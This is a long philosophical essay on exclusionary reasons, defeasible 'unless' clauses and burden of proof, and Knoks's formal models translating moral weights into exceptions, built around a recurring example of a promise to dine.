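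On Whiting's account, the promise can still lead Colin to turn his attention from the book to his son. But directing one's attention is a mental act, and a reason to do it is an ordinary reason. The promise then helps explain why Colin chose as he did, much as a decent upbringing may explain why someone keeps her promises without being her reason for keeping them.

Since not everyone shares this intuition, Whiting also gives an argument about credit. A person who acts for a good, undefeated reason deserves credit. Suppose Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to, but acts on the promise only because someone will reward her for acting creditably. She deserves no credit, so Whiting concludes that she is not really acting on the promise.

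Sekine (2026), in *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*, answers by replacing the reward in Whiting's example with a different further reason. If Kelly goes to the pub because she promised, and does so out of respect for the practice of promising, she does seem to deserve credit. The problem in Whiting's example is therefore the reward, not her having a reason for acting for a reason. Sekine also doubts that acting for an undefeated reason always earns credit, since nobody deserves credit for choosing a normal glass of apple juice over a tiny one.

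Keeling (2023) argues in *Controlling our Reasons* that we have some control over the reasons for which we act. If someone volunteers only to improve her CV, we tell her that she ought to do it to help people. We want her to carry on volunteering, so we are criticising only her reason. It is fair to hold people accountable only for what they can control, so this criticism is fair only if she has some control over her reason.

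We cannot control which reasons we act for simply by choosing them. If you offer Keeling twenty euros to bake bread for the reason that it would make you happy, she cannot earn the money just by deciding to bake for that reason. She compares this control to our control over our beliefs, which we cannot choose at will but which respond to evidence. In her example, Julia volunteers to improve her CV, reads some ethics, and comes to believe that personal gain is a bad kind of reason for volunteering. She keeps volunteering, but now to help others. Keeling admits that this might be a case of undercutting, so her reply supports the claim that we can respond to reasons about reasons more than it supports Raz's claim that exclusion is distinctive.

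In later work, summarised in Keeling (2025), *Responding to Second-Order Reasons*, she describes the response in two parts. First, the further reason either causes the original reason to take effect or blocks it. Second, the person is disposed to believe that the original reason is, or is not, of an appropriate kind. Colin would fit this description if his promise stopped the book from moving him because he saw the book as the wrong kind of reason for this decision.

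Sekine discusses an experiment that gives some evidence about how well people disregard reasons. Judges considered a sexual assault case. Of those who saw no evidence about the alleged victim's sexual history, 49.1% said they would convict. Other judges saw such evidence and had to decide whether the law allowed them to use it. Only 7.7% of those who ruled it admissible would convict, compared with 20% of those who ruled it inadmissible. If the judges who ruled it inadmissible had ignored it completely, we would expect a figure close to 49.1%. Giuseppe Rocché takes the result to suggest that we cannot exclude reasons at all, while Sekine thinks it shows only that this is difficult. The judges who ruled the evidence inadmissible may also have differed from the others in some other way, and we cannot tell from an average whether a few of them ignored it completely or many ignored it partly.

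Whiting's alternative also has a problem. As Kiesewetter points out, promising to decide only on certain grounds is different from promising to try to. If Colin concentrates hard on his son but still bases his decision on the book, he has kept the second promise but broken the first.

### Does exclusion override the balance of reasons?

Kiesewetter accepts that there are exclusionary reasons but denies that they ever oblige us to act against the balance of reasons. He defends what he calls the Balancing View, on which a person ought to do something if and only if her reasons for doing it outweigh any set of reasons for an alternative, meaning something she could do instead of it but not along with it.

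One could try to keep Raz's verdict about Colin by weighing only the reasons that are not excluded. Kiesewetter objects that an exclusionary reason excludes others only if it is itself undefeated, so this proposal relies on an unexplained notion of defeat. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain obligations by the weight of reasons.

His own solution depends on whether Colin can choose the state school and still keep his promise. Suppose he cannot, because he knows that the private school is better for his son and could choose the state school only for an excluded reason. Then keeping the promise and choosing the state school are alternatives, and we can compare the reasons for each. If the reasons for keeping the promise are stronger, they outweigh the reasons for choosing the state school in the ordinary way. If they are weaker, the promise is defeated and does not exclude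 any reasons.

Raz held in 1975 that exclusionary reasons always prevail over the reasons they exclude, regardless of strength. Kiesewetter objects with a case in which someone has promised you $100 if you do not act today for reasons based on other people's welfare. You then come across a drowning child whom you can save only by acting for such a reason. If exclusionary reasons always prevailed, it would follow that you ought to let the child drown.

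Colin might be able to keep his promise and also conform to the balance of reasons. If he wrongly believes that the state school is better for his son, he can do both by choosing it for the boy's sake. Kiesewetter thinks that he ought to do both, and Raz eventually agreed, writing in 2021 that "one should satisfy the reason, as well as satisfy the exclusionary one".

Telling Colin that he ought to do something he could do only because of a mistake is odd. One might object that if people ought to do something, they must be able to do it for the right reasons. Kiesewetter replies that, if so, the promise and the reasons for the state school compete after all, and the stronger side determines what Colin ought to do. The weights of 5 and 7 did not include the promise itself, and what a well-informed Colin ought to do depends on how much that promise matters.

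*Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* takes a similar view of orders, arguing that weightier reasons can defeat a legitimate order even if the order excludes them. Exclusion may then seem to make no difference, and Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons are never needed in deliberation. Kiesewetter disagrees, arguing that they still affect which reasons we should act for and can be decisive when we cannot satisfy everything.

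Kiesewetter finds something like Raz's kind of defeat in the morality of rights. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, and the same seems true if he could save twenty. Kiesewetter suggests that the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to save any one person, and also prevents the reasons to save several people from adding up.

### What to record

Suppose that you have a lot of work to do on the evening of the dinner, and that you have promised your partner not to cancel on friends because of work. Someone analysing your situation should make a different kind of entry for each fact:

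- **The threat:** the promise to dine gives you no reason to go, so it has no weight to compare with anything.
- **The drowning child:** you have a reason to dine and a stronger reason to save the child, and both remain in force.
- **The work:** you have a reason to stay at home, with its full weight, but your promise to your partner excludes it. The entry should include what that promise covers, how strong it is, and whether you could stay at home for some other reason.

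Anyone who agrees with Horty would cross out the work as a reason to stay at home, and would need a separate entry to explain why you may still regret not getting it done. On Kiesewetter's view, the details in the last entry can change the verdict. If you also have a fever, you can stay at home for that reason and keep your promise to your partner, even if you feel well enough to answer a few emails. If work is your only reason to stay at home, you have to weigh it against the promise. A report that could wait until morning would not justify breaking the promise, but if you are a surgeon and the hospital needs you to operate, you should go to the hospital.

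## What "unless" says, and who has to show the exception

If a threat removes the force of a promise, we can add the threat to the principle as an exception. With P for the promise and T for the threat, we get "If P, you ought to dine, unless T". This sentence has two readings, which lead to different conclusions only when we don't know whether there was a threat.

Suppose your neighbour knows that you promised to dine with someone this evening, but not how you came to promise. On what we can call the requirement reading, she has to establish both that you promised and that you weren't threatened into it before she can conclude that you ought to go. On the default reading, the promise is enough to support that conclusion, which stands until somebody shows that there was a threat.

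| What your neighbour knows | Requirement reading | Default reading |
|---|---|---|
| You promised, and nobody threatened you | You ought to dine | You ought to dine |
| You promised under threat | No obligation follows | No obligation follows |
| You promised, and she has no information about threats | No obligation follows | You ought to dine |

The requirement reading gives the strict rule that if P and not-T, then you ought to dine. If the premises are true, nothing she learns later can overturn an inference from that rule. But she can seldom use it, because she would also have to rule out fraud, a later release from the promise, and every other exception in the principle. The default reading lets her draw a conclusion from the information she has, though she may have to withdraw it later.

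The ambiguity affects only what your neighbour may conclude, not whether the promise binds you.

### Reiter's consistency condition

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, gave the default reading a precise form, and published the work as a journal article in 1980. An ordinary rule of inference lets us derive one formula from others. A default rule also has what TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) calls a consistency condition. We can write the principle about the dinner like this:

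P : O(dine) & ¬T / O(dine)

The premise comes before the colon, the consistency condition between the colon and the slash, and the conclusion after the slash. Under this rule, if P holds and our beliefs do not rule out that you ought to dine and that nobody threatened you, we conclude that you ought to dine. We do not have to prove that there was no threat.

The summer school ESSLLI (2015) teaches a procedure for applying such rules, which begins with a guess about the beliefs we will end up with. For your neighbour, it goes as follows:

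1. She guesses that she will end up believing P and O(dine).
2. She starts with what she knows, which is only P.
3. She checks that the rule is triggered. It is, because P is its premise.
4. She checks that "you ought to dine and nobody threatened you" is consistent with her guess. It is.
5. She adds O(dine). Her beliefs now match the guess, so the guess was a good one.

If she also knows T, the rule fails at step 4, and she ends up with only P and T. She concludes neither that you ought to stay at home nor that you have no obligation to dine. The second conclusion would be unjustified, because you might be obliged to go for another reason, such as the host being ill and needing a visit.

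One could instead write the exception as a separate strict rule. Antoniou does this with an example from German law, in which the state usually expels foreigners who commit crimes, but not political refugees. If we wrote the threat as the rule "if T, you have no obligation to dine", it would cancel an obligation that came from the host's illness as well as one that came from the promise. An undercutting defeater is therefore better placed in the consistency condition.

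Reiter's condition is all or nothing. Suppose your neighbour has heard a rumour that your host threatens people, and thinks it 60 per cent likely that he threatened you. She doesn't yet believe that he did, so the absence of a threat is still consistent with her beliefs, and by the rule she should still conclude that you ought to dine. She needs a further standard for when the evidence of a threat is good enough to accept. Courts have such standards, and the philosophical debate about "unless" began with courts.

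### Hart's example of a contract

The debate goes back to Hart's paper *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, printed in 1949. Kotsoglou (2017), in *The Syntax of Legal Exceptions*, recounts its main example. A law student learns that a valid contract requires at least two parties, an offer by one, acceptance by the other, consideration (roughly, something given or promised in return) and, in some cases, a written memorandum. Hart thought she still would not understand what a contract is. She would also have to learn what can defeat the claim that a contract is valid even when all these conditions hold, such as one party having signed under duress or being under age. Hart thought that explaining such a concept requires the word "unless" followed by a list of defeating conditions.

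A defendant can therefore answer a claim in two ways. She can deny one of the conditions, such as that she accepted the offer, or she can admit them all and plead a recognised exception. You could likewise tell your host "I never promised", or "I promised, but only because you threatened me".

The standard criticism is that we can turn every defeating condition into a negative requirement. A valid contract then needs an offer, acceptance, consideration, the absence of duress, and so on. If the list is complete, these conditions are necessary and sufficient, and "unless" is only a convenient way of writing them down. Frederick Schauer, who has defended a view of this kind, gives the example of a speed limit in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Instead of making an exception for people driving to hospital, we could address the limit only to people who are not driving there while pregnant or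 ill.

Hart anticipated the phrase "negative condition" and thought it had the wrong implications, but it is hard to find a clear explanation of why in his paper. He later disowned the paper, mainly because of a different claim, that saying someone performed an action ascribes responsibility rather than describing what happened. Even his critics found defeasibility the most agreeable part of the paper, according to Loui's *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (1995).

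### Proof and the absence of proof

The legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida offers a better answer to the criticism in *Allowing for Exceptions* (2015), which Schauer and Kotsoglou both review. He points out that the difference between a condition and an exception does not depend on which of them is negative. A court has to establish the absence of consent to convict someone of rape, but it can convict someone of murder without establishing the absence of self-defence.

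For any alleged fact X, Duarte d'Almeida distinguishes four possibilities: there is proof of X, there is proof of not-X, there is no proof of X, and there is no proof of not-X. The last two can both be true, as when there is no evidence either way. In his formula for a defeasible decision, a court is right to decide for the plaintiff if there is proof of everything the plaintiff has to establish (P) and no proof of any admissible exception (D).

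The critics would rewrite this as "P and not D", which doesn't specify whether the court needs proof that there was no exception or only an absence of proof that there was one. A judge who knew everything would not need this distinction, so the critics are right about the facts on which a contract's validity depends. But they have not shown how a judge who knows only some of those facts should decide.

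Kotsoglou accepts much of this but objects that Duarte d'Almeida explains defeasibility by uncertainty, which every real decision involves. Kotsoglou thinks defeasibility is distinctive because we reach a conclusion with no information at all about possible defeaters. The formula already covers that case, so the objection looks more like a change of emphasis than a refutation.

The formula faces a more serious difficulty outside court. A court with no evidence of self-defence may be right to convict a woman even if she was defending herself. But it would be odd to say that you really ought to keep your promise to dine because you can't prove that your host threatened you. The proof-based account covers what other people may conclude about your obligation, but you know about the threat, and the promise has no force for you.

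Schauer describes the account in terms of the burden of proof, where whoever relies on a rule has to show that it applies and whoever wants to escape it has to show the exception. Duarte d'Almeida is more reserved about this vocabulary. A review in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books reports that he considers the burden of proof a matter of procedural tactics. Rules about the burden also vary. Schauer notes that a legal system could require a defendant to show that self-defence was more likely than not, or require the prosecution to disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt once she has raised it. The second arrangement fits the formula if we set a very low standard for proof of D, so that a reasonable possibility of self-defence is enough. If nobody mentions self-defence, the court can still convict.

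Outside the law, nobody has laid down who must show an exception to "keep your promises". One argument for the default reading is that threats are rare, though Antoniou observes that we may adopt a default conclusion that is not the most probable one because the opposite mistake could be a disaster, and gives the presumption of innocence as the best example. Another is that you know whether somebody threatened you and your neighbour doesn't, so it is reasonable to expect you to mention it. That would be reasonable even if such threats were common, though your neighbour might then be wise to ask.

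You may be the one who lacks information about other exceptions. The default reading lets you draw a conclusion when you have no evidence of an exception, but it doesn't entitle you to avoid the evidence. If you hear shouting from the canal, you can't hold on to the conclusion that you ought to go to dinner by deliberately not looking.

### Toulmin's layout of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave "unless" a fixed place in his diagram of an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his example, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that Harry is a British subject. The warrant connecting them is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and its backing is the relevant statutes. Harry is therefore presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American. Toulmin calls "presumably" the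 qualifier and the "unless" clause the rebuttal.

The word "presumably" suits the default reading. If we had already checked Harry's parents and his later history, we could leave it out.

The dinner argument has the same layout. You promised, and people generally ought to keep their promises, so presumably you ought to dine, unless your host threatened you or a child is drowning. Both exceptions follow the same "unless", although the threat is an undercutting defeater and the drowning child is a rebutting one. Toulmin's own example has a similar mixture. If Harry's parents were aliens, his birth in Bermuda does not make him British, but he might have become British in some other way. Toulmin treats Harry's becoming an American as a reason to think that he is not British at all.

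The "unless" slot in Toulmin's layout would also have to hold exclusionary reasons. The layout is a useful reminder that there may be exceptions, but it does not record which kind each one is, so we cannot use it to tell whether you should still go to dinner once the child is safe.

### Cicero's argument from exceptions

Lawyers sometimes argue from the exception back to the rule, on the maxim that the exception proves the rule. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, traces the maxim to a speech by Cicero and rejects the common explanation that "proves" here means "tests".

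Opponents of Lucius Cornelius Balbus, a man from what is now Cadiz, challenged his Roman citizenship in court. Some of Rome's treaties with other peoples forbade giving their members Roman citizenship. The treaty with Balbus's city had no such clause, but the prosecutor apparently argued that the same ban should apply. Cicero, who won the case, replied that the bans were exceptions, and that if it took a special clause to forbid citizenship, Rome must have allowed it where there was no clause.

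On Holton's analysis, treating a case as an exception supports the rule because people who do so concede that they accept a rule to which the case is an exception. To conclude that the rule exists, we also need the premise that a rule exists if the relevant people accept it. That premise is plausible for Roman policy and much of the law, but less plausible for morality. If your host admits that a promise made under threat does not bind, he shows that he thinks other promises do, but he could be wrong about that.

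The inference can also fail in law, because people sometimes add exceptions they do not need. The English judge Lord Kenyon used the maxim in 1790 but refused to apply it to a statute two years later. He thought that anxious members of Parliament had added the last clause after the act was drafted, and that the first section would never have covered the excepted cases anyway.

Holton also has to explain how a rule can still hold when it has exceptions. He takes up a remark from Hart's later book, *The Concept of Law* (1961): "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Hart's example was a promise to visit a friend, which one breaks to look after someone dangerously ill. He thought no list of such exceptions would be complete. But if we replace the list with "unless there is reason not to", the rule becomes trivial.

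Holton's solution is a clause he calls "That's it". One argument supersedes another if its factual premises include all of the other's plus at least one more, and its rule leads to an incompatible verdict. For example, "you promised under threat, so you are not bound to dine" supersedes "you promised, so you are bound to dine". "That's it" means that no argument with true factual premises and a true moral rule supersedes the original. We add this clause to the rule as a condition, and then need a separate premise that the condition holds.

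This is a version of the requirement reading, with one very general requirement in place of a list. John Horty objected to a proposal of this kind, arguing that we could never verify such an open-ended premise, and preferred a default logic like Reiter's. Holton replies that he is not offering a procedure for reaching decisions. He thinks we usually reach a verdict in some other way, then use a rule to confirm it and justify it to others, and that we don't need certainty to do this. The two approaches can work together. Your neighbour can use Reiter's rule to decide what to believe, and Holton's clause to state what would have to be true for her argument to be sound.

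### Experiments on the meaning of "unless"

Textbooks often equate "unless" with "if not", though linguists such as von Fintel (1991) have found many problems with this. Nadathur and Lassiter, in *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, tested the difference by showing people pictures of 20 red and blue marbles, some with dots. Participants judged sentences such as "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" true or false. The analysis covers 155 native English speakers. In the trials below, every red marble had a dot, and the experimenters varied the share of blue marbles that had one.

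| Blue marbles with dots | Judged the "unless" sentence true | Judged the "if it is not blue" sentence true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 97% |
| 20% to 80% | 41% to 66% | 67% to 79% |
| All | 15% | 67% |

When all the marbles had dots, most people rejected "unless" and accepted "if not". When none had dots, 5.5% accepted "No marble has a dot unless it is blue", compared with 60% for the "if not" version. Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that the two expressions assert the same thing, but that "unless" also presupposes that the speaker has a reason not to make the simpler, unqualified statement. This fits Cicero's argument, which depends on the assumption that an exception clause makes some difference.

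The middle row is also relevant to promises. If "unless" meant that the excepted cases never fit the rule, people should have rejected the sentence whenever some blue marbles had dots. They rejected plainly false sentences about 98% of the time, but about half of them accepted this one. So "you ought to dine unless your host threatened you" suggests that a threat would free you from going, but it allows that something else could still oblige you to go. The experiment can't show whether people prefer the requirement reading or the default reading, because the participants could see every marble.

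### When people accept an exception

Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff (2015), in *Defeasible reasoning with legal conditionals*, studied whether people withdraw an "ought" when they learn of an exception. They gave laypeople and "lawyers" (mostly law students) a rule from the German penal code, such as "if a person kills another human, then the person should be punished for manslaughter", and told them that somebody had committed the offence. They then added a circumstance and asked whether the offender should be punished.

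In the first experiment, with 22 lawyers and 26 laypeople, almost nobody let the offender off when the added circumstance was irrelevant, such as a love of train travel. When German law recognised the circumstance as a possible excuse, lawyers decided against punishment in 51% of cases and laypeople in 36%. The lawyers' figure may be this low because some of these excuses leave the decision to the judge.

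The second experiment, with 21 lawyers and 40 laypeople, paired the same kinds of excuse with offences that provoke different degrees of moral outrage. The excuses were a psychological disorder that removed responsibility, an unavoidable mistake about the law, and coercion by threats to life and limb. Half of the laypeople were told to follow the legal system, and half to follow their own sense of justice. The table gives the percentage of decisions against punishment.

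| Group | High outrage (such as child sexual abuse) | Medium (such as handling stolen goods) | Low (such as illegal gambling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, own sense of justice | 24% | 60% | 64% |
| Laypeople, legal system | 28% | 56% | 57% |
| Lawyers, legal system | 64% | 80% | 74% |

Laypeople evidently understood that these circumstances could excuse someone, since they usually accepted them for the milder offences. Outrage seems to have made them less willing to accept them, though Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff acknowledge that the severity of the offence may also play a part. *Should the person be punished?*, a thesis covering these experiments and several later ones, adds that laypeople were readier to consider exceptions for outrageous offences when asked whether the offender *will* be punished. This suggests that their reluctance came partly from being asked whether the offender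 *should* be punished.

In a third experiment, 20 lawyers and 20 laypeople had to think of circumstances themselves. The groups did about equally well at listing aggravating ones, but laypeople listed an average of only 1.6 that would excuse the offender, while lawyers listed 4.6. The more outrageous the offence, the fewer excuses laypeople listed relative to aggravating circumstances.

That is a practical problem for the default reading, on which the conclusion stands if nobody produces an exception. Missing a dinner is much less serious than the worst of these offences, but a friend of the host who is furious with you for missing it may still be bad at thinking of excuses for you, and ought to ask you what happened.

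## Putting exceptions in the principle, in the weights, or in both

We can write "unless a child is drowning" into the principle about promises, or keep that principle short and give more weight to the principle about rescue. These options go with different views of moral principles. On the first view, a principle states what you ought to do but has exception clauses. On the second, principles are contributory, meaning that each one specifies only what counts for or against an act. Knoks (2021), in *Moral Principles*, builds a simple formal model of each view and of a third that combines them, and argues that the views are closer than philosophers usually think.

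All three models start from a set of facts, W, and a set of rules, D. Every rule has a premise and a conclusion, and is triggered if its premise follows from W. Knoks calls the facts and rules, together with any ranking of the rules, a "context". In the case of the dinner and the drowning child, W contains P, C, and the fact that you cannot both dine and save the child.

### Weights without exceptions

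In the contributory model, "X / Y" means that X counts in favour of Y. The dinner case needs two such rules and a ranking:

- Promise rule: P / dine
- Rescue rule: C / save
- Priority: promise rule < rescue rule

The symbol < means that the rescue rule is strictly stronger, while ≤ would mean that it is at least as strong. The ranking applies only to this situation, so a serious promise can outweigh a minor need for help in another.

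Two different rules are contrary if their conclusions cannot both be true. The model then needs three more definitions:

- Outweighed: a rule is outweighed if some triggered rule is contrary to it and at least as strong.
- Binding: a rule is binding if it is triggered and not outweighed.
- Ought: OX follows if the conclusions of the binding rules entail X.

Both rules are triggered here, but the rescue rule outweighs the promise rule. Only the rescue rule is binding, so you ought to save the child. The promise is still a reason to dine, because in this model it counts as one whenever the promise rule is triggered. That fits Ross's view that you owe your host something afterwards.

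Knoks assumes that we can always compare the strength of two contrary rules. If both are triggered, the stronger rule outweighs the weaker one, and equally strong rules outweigh each other, so the two are never both binding. The model therefore avoids the contradictory obligations that strict rules produced, unless a single rule has a contradictory conclusion.

The definition of "contrary" also covers clashes among three or more rules, with an odd result. Suppose you have reasons to dine with your host, to visit your sister and to be home by ten, and you can do any two of these but not all three. Each pair of rules then counts as contrary. If the three differ in strength, the strongest outweighs both of the others, even though you could follow it together with either one.

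### Exceptions without weights

In the second model, rules lead directly to obligations and may have exceptions. "X : ¬Z / OY" means that if X, it ought to be that Y, unless Z. There is no ranking:

- Promise rule: P : ¬C / O(dine)
- Rescue rule: C / O(save)

A rule is admissible if it is triggered and W does not establish any of its exceptions. This definition gives "unless" its default reading. OX follows if it is derivable in standard deontic logic from the conclusions of the admissible rules. The promise rule is triggered, but W contains C, so only the rescue rule is admissible and you ought to save the child.

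To avoid contradictory obligations, Knoks assumes that whenever two rules are contrary, at least one has the other's premise among its exceptions. No two rules may have the same premise and conclusion but different exceptions.

Dancy and others have argued that this view cannot explain why you still owe your host an apology. Knoks (2020), in *Defeasibility in Epistemology*, replies that the promise rule is triggered even though it is not admissible, so the promise counts as a defeated reason. Regret about missing dinner is then appropriate if you had a reason to dine and every such reason was defeated. Knoks suspects that the objection comes from writing a principle as one long conditional, such as "if you promised and no child is drowning, you ought to dine". Such a conditional either fits your situation or doesn't, whereas separating the premise from the exceptions allows a rule to be triggered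 but defeated.

### Why weights cannot cancel a coerced promise

Now suppose there is no child, but your host got the promise by threatening you. W contains P and T. In the contributory model, P triggers the rule P / dine, and only a contrary rule can stop it from producing an obligation, so we would have to add a rule such as "T / not dine" that is at least as strong as the promise rule. Knoks objects that your promise would then still be a reason to dine, although an outweighed one. Intuitively, the coerced promise gives you no reason to go at all.

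The extra rule also causes other problems. If it is stronger than the promise rule, you ought to stay away, but we wanted the threat only to free you from going. Making the two rules equally strong avoids this, since neither is then binding. But if your host's illness is a weaker reason to dine than an ordinary promise, the rule about the threat outweighs the illness.

An atomist could instead change the premise to "you freely promised" and write the rule as "(P & ¬T) / dine". The threat then prevents the rule from being triggered, so no unwanted reason remains. However, this returns to the requirement reading, so your neighbour, who knows only that you promised, could not use the rule.

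### The mixed model

The third model has both exceptions and weights. Its rules have conclusions without an O, because they are still contributory:

- Promise rule: P : ¬T / dine
- Rescue rule: C / save
- Priority: promise rule < rescue rule

The promise rule now means that your promise counts in favour of dining, unless you made it under threat. The definitions change accordingly:

- Undercut: a rule is undercut if W establishes one of its exceptions.
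- Outweighed: a rule is outweighed if some triggered rule is contrary to it, at least as strong, and not undercut.
- Optimal: a rule is optimal if it is triggered and neither undercut nor outweighed.
- Ought: OX follows if the conclusions of the optimal rules entail X.
- Reason: X is a reason for Y if a rule leading from X to Y is triggered and not undercut.

| Facts | Promise rule | Obligation | Is the promise a reason to dine? |
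|---|---|---|---|
| P | Optimal | O(dine) | Yes |
| P, C | Outweighed | O(save) | Yes |
| P, T | Undercut | None | No |
| P, T, C | Undercut and outweighed | O(save) | No |

The second and fourth rows give the same obligation, but in the second row only, you owe your host an apology for breaking a promise. We can add a rule for when your host is ill, and the threat will not affect that rule.

None of the three models accommodates excluded reasons as Raz understood them. Knoks suggests that a rule that removes another from consideration is much like an exception to it, which fits Horty's view of exclusion.

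### Turning weights into exceptions

Knoks gives a procedure for translating a mixed context into one that has only exceptions. For every rule, we find each contrary rule that is at least as strong, and add its premise to the first rule's exceptions. Then we put an O in front of the conclusions and discard the ranking. In symbols, with r and s for rules, each rule r becomes:

premise(r) : exceptions(r) ∪ {¬premise(s) : s is contrary to r and r ≤ s} / O(conclusion(r))

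The same procedure works for a contributory context, where the rules have no exceptions to begin with. It turns our first pair of rules into the second pair as follows:

1. The rescue rule is contrary to P / dine and stronger, so we add its premise, C, as an exception. The result is P : ¬C / O(dine).
2. The only rule contrary to C / save is weaker, so we add no exceptions. The result is C / O(save).

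To translate back, we look for exceptions that are also premises of contrary rules. C is both an exception to the promise rule and the premise of the rescue rule, so we remove it from the exceptions and record that the promise rule ≤ the rescue rule.

If we start from the mixed version of the promise rule, we get P : {¬T, ¬C} / O(dine), which says that you ought to dine if you promised, unless you promised under threat or a child is drowning. Both exceptions now follow the same "unless", as they did in Toulmin's layout. We can still tell them apart by the other rules, because C is the premise of a contrary rule and so outweighs the promise, while T is not and so undercuts it. Knoks accordingly defines a rule as undercut in the exceptions-only model when W establishes one of its exceptions and that exception is not the premise of any contrary rule.

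Two contexts c and c′ are equivalent, in Knoks's sense, if they agree about reasons, defeat and obligations. For all X, Y and Z:

1. X is a reason for Y in c ⇔ X is a reason for Y in c′.
2. Z outweighs X as a reason for Y in c ⇔ Z defeats X as a reason for Y in c′.
3. OX follows from c ⇔ OX follows from c′.

Knoks states two main results. The first is that every contributory context is equivalent to a "simple" one, and vice versa. A simple context is an exceptions-only context where every exception is the premise of a contrary rule. The second result is that every "regular" mixed context is equivalent to an exceptions-only context, and every exceptions-only context is equivalent to a mixed one. A mixed context is regular if no rule has the premise of a contrary rule among its exceptions.

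Translating a context that ranks obligations into one that uses only exceptions can lose information. Suppose you have promised to dine with your host and also have to return his umbrella this evening. You can do both, so the translation adds no exceptions, whichever matters more. Two contexts that rank the two obligations differently therefore become the same exceptions-only context. Knoks calls the lost ranking "surplus information" because it makes no difference to what you ought to do.

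### Problems with the equivalence

The coerced promise shows that the first clause of the equivalence needs a different definition of "reason". In the mixed model, the promise is not a reason to dine when W contains P and T. The translated rule is P : ¬T / O(dine). Under Knoks's initial definition for the exceptions-only model, X is a reason for Y whenever the corresponding rule is triggered. This rule is triggered, so the coerced promise would be a reason in that model, and the two contexts would differ on whether the promise is a reason.

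They agree if we also require that the rule is not undercut, under the later definition of "undercut". Knoks's proof appears to assume this, because it derives the claim about reasons from a lemma about which rules are undercut. The earlier dissertation makes the requirement explicit, and so does Knoks's *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, which applies similar models to rules about belief.

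A more serious problem concerns obligations. Suppose your host threatened you into promising to come to dinner, and a friend needs company this evening (call this fact F). Keeping your friend company means missing the dinner, and F is a weaker reason than an ordinary promise.

| | Mixed model | Its translation |
|---|---|---|
| Promise rule | P : ¬T / dine | P : ¬T / O(dine) |
| Friend rule | F / not dine | F : ¬P / O(not dine) |
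| Priority | Friend rule < promise rule | None |
| What follows from P, T and F | O(not dine) | No obligation |

In the mixed model, the threat undercuts the promise rule, so that rule cannot outweigh the friend rule, and you ought to keep your friend company. In the translation, "you promised" is an exception to the friend rule. You did promise, so the friend rule does not apply, even though the threat undercuts the promise rule. The mixed context is regular, so this is a counterexample to the second result as Knoks states it. Translating back from the exceptions-only rules fails in the same way.

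In the dissertation's version of the mixed model, an undercut rule can still outweigh another rule. The translation then gives the same obligations as the original, but only because both let a void promise defeat your friend's need for company. The 2021 model gives a better verdict, but the translation does not reflect the change. The translation still gives the same obligations when no undercut rule would otherwise have outweighed an optimal one. The first result avoids this problem because contributory rules cannot be undercut.

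The translation goes wrong because an exception refers to a fact, and the fact that you promised remains true even when your promise no longer counts. Sometimes we want an exception to last in this way. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* discusses three generalisations: Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million, and new employees in department X tend to have at least half a million. For a new employee in department X, the third defeats the second. If defeating the second reinstated the first, we would wrongly conclude that this person was a millionaire. Making new employees an exception to the first generalisation prevents this, even when the second is defeated.

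Your friend needs an exception that disappears when the promise loses its force, so we could write "unless your promise is a reason to dine" instead of "unless you promised". Antoniou, Billington and colleagues use a similar device in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* to remove priorities from a related system. They introduce new propositions meaning roughly that a stronger rule has overruled a given rule, and prove that the original conclusions still follow. Applying this idea to Knoks's model would repair the translation, but some exceptions would then be claims about what counts as a reason rather than ordinary facts.

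Translating exceptions into weights can also fail because exceptions, unlike strengths, can run in a circle. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal invite you to separate dinners on the same evening. Bea's invitation is an exception to the rule about Ann's, Cal's is an exception to the rule about Bea's, and Ann's is an exception to the rule about Cal's. Under these exceptions, if only Ann and Cal invite you, you should accept Ann's invitation. But the translation makes each rule in the circle at least as strong as the one before it, so all three are equally strong, and Ann's and Cal's cancel out. It may be hard to find a sensible moral principle that behaves like this, but Knoks's first result needs an assumption that excludes such circles.

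### When one fact both undercuts and outweighs

In a regular mixed context, the ranking settles conflicts between rules, and exceptions deal with other facts. In an irregular one, the premise of one rule is also an exception to a contrary rule. Knoks gives a tentative example in which an object looks red to you but an infallible oracle tells you it is blue. One could hold that the oracle's testimony both outweighs and undercuts the evidence of your eyes, though Knoks admits this is controversial.

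For a more ordinary example, suppose the threat frees you from your promise and also gives you a reason to stay away from your host. The mixed model can represent the first effect with P : ¬T / dine, so that the promise gives you no reason to go, and the second with T / not dine.

In the exceptions-only model, the rules P : ¬T / O(dine) and T / O(not dine) give the same obligation. But T is now the premise of a contrary rule, so it counts as outweighing the promise instead of undercutting it. Merely adding a reason not to dine therefore makes the coerced promise once again a reason to dine.

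Someone who prefers the exceptions-only model could reply that your reason to stay away is that your host is dangerous, not that he threatened you. If we change the premise of the second rule to match, T undercuts the promise again. This is a reasonable way to describe the case, but it would be strange if the wording of a different rule determined whether your promise gave you a reason to dine.

In another kind of irregular context, the premise of the weaker rule undercuts the stronger rule. Knoks finds such contexts "borderline incoherent", but there seems to be a coherent example. Suppose you borrow a book and its owner then decides to give it to you. The duty to return what you borrow is normally stronger than the reason not to refuse a present, but here the gift ends the duty and also gives you the weaker reason.

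### What the choice of format changes

Whoever writes the rules must first judge whether the child's life matters more than the dinner and whether a threat voids a promise, because none of these formats settles either question. We can record the first judgement as a ranking or as an exception, and the verdict in the case of the dinner and the child will be the same.

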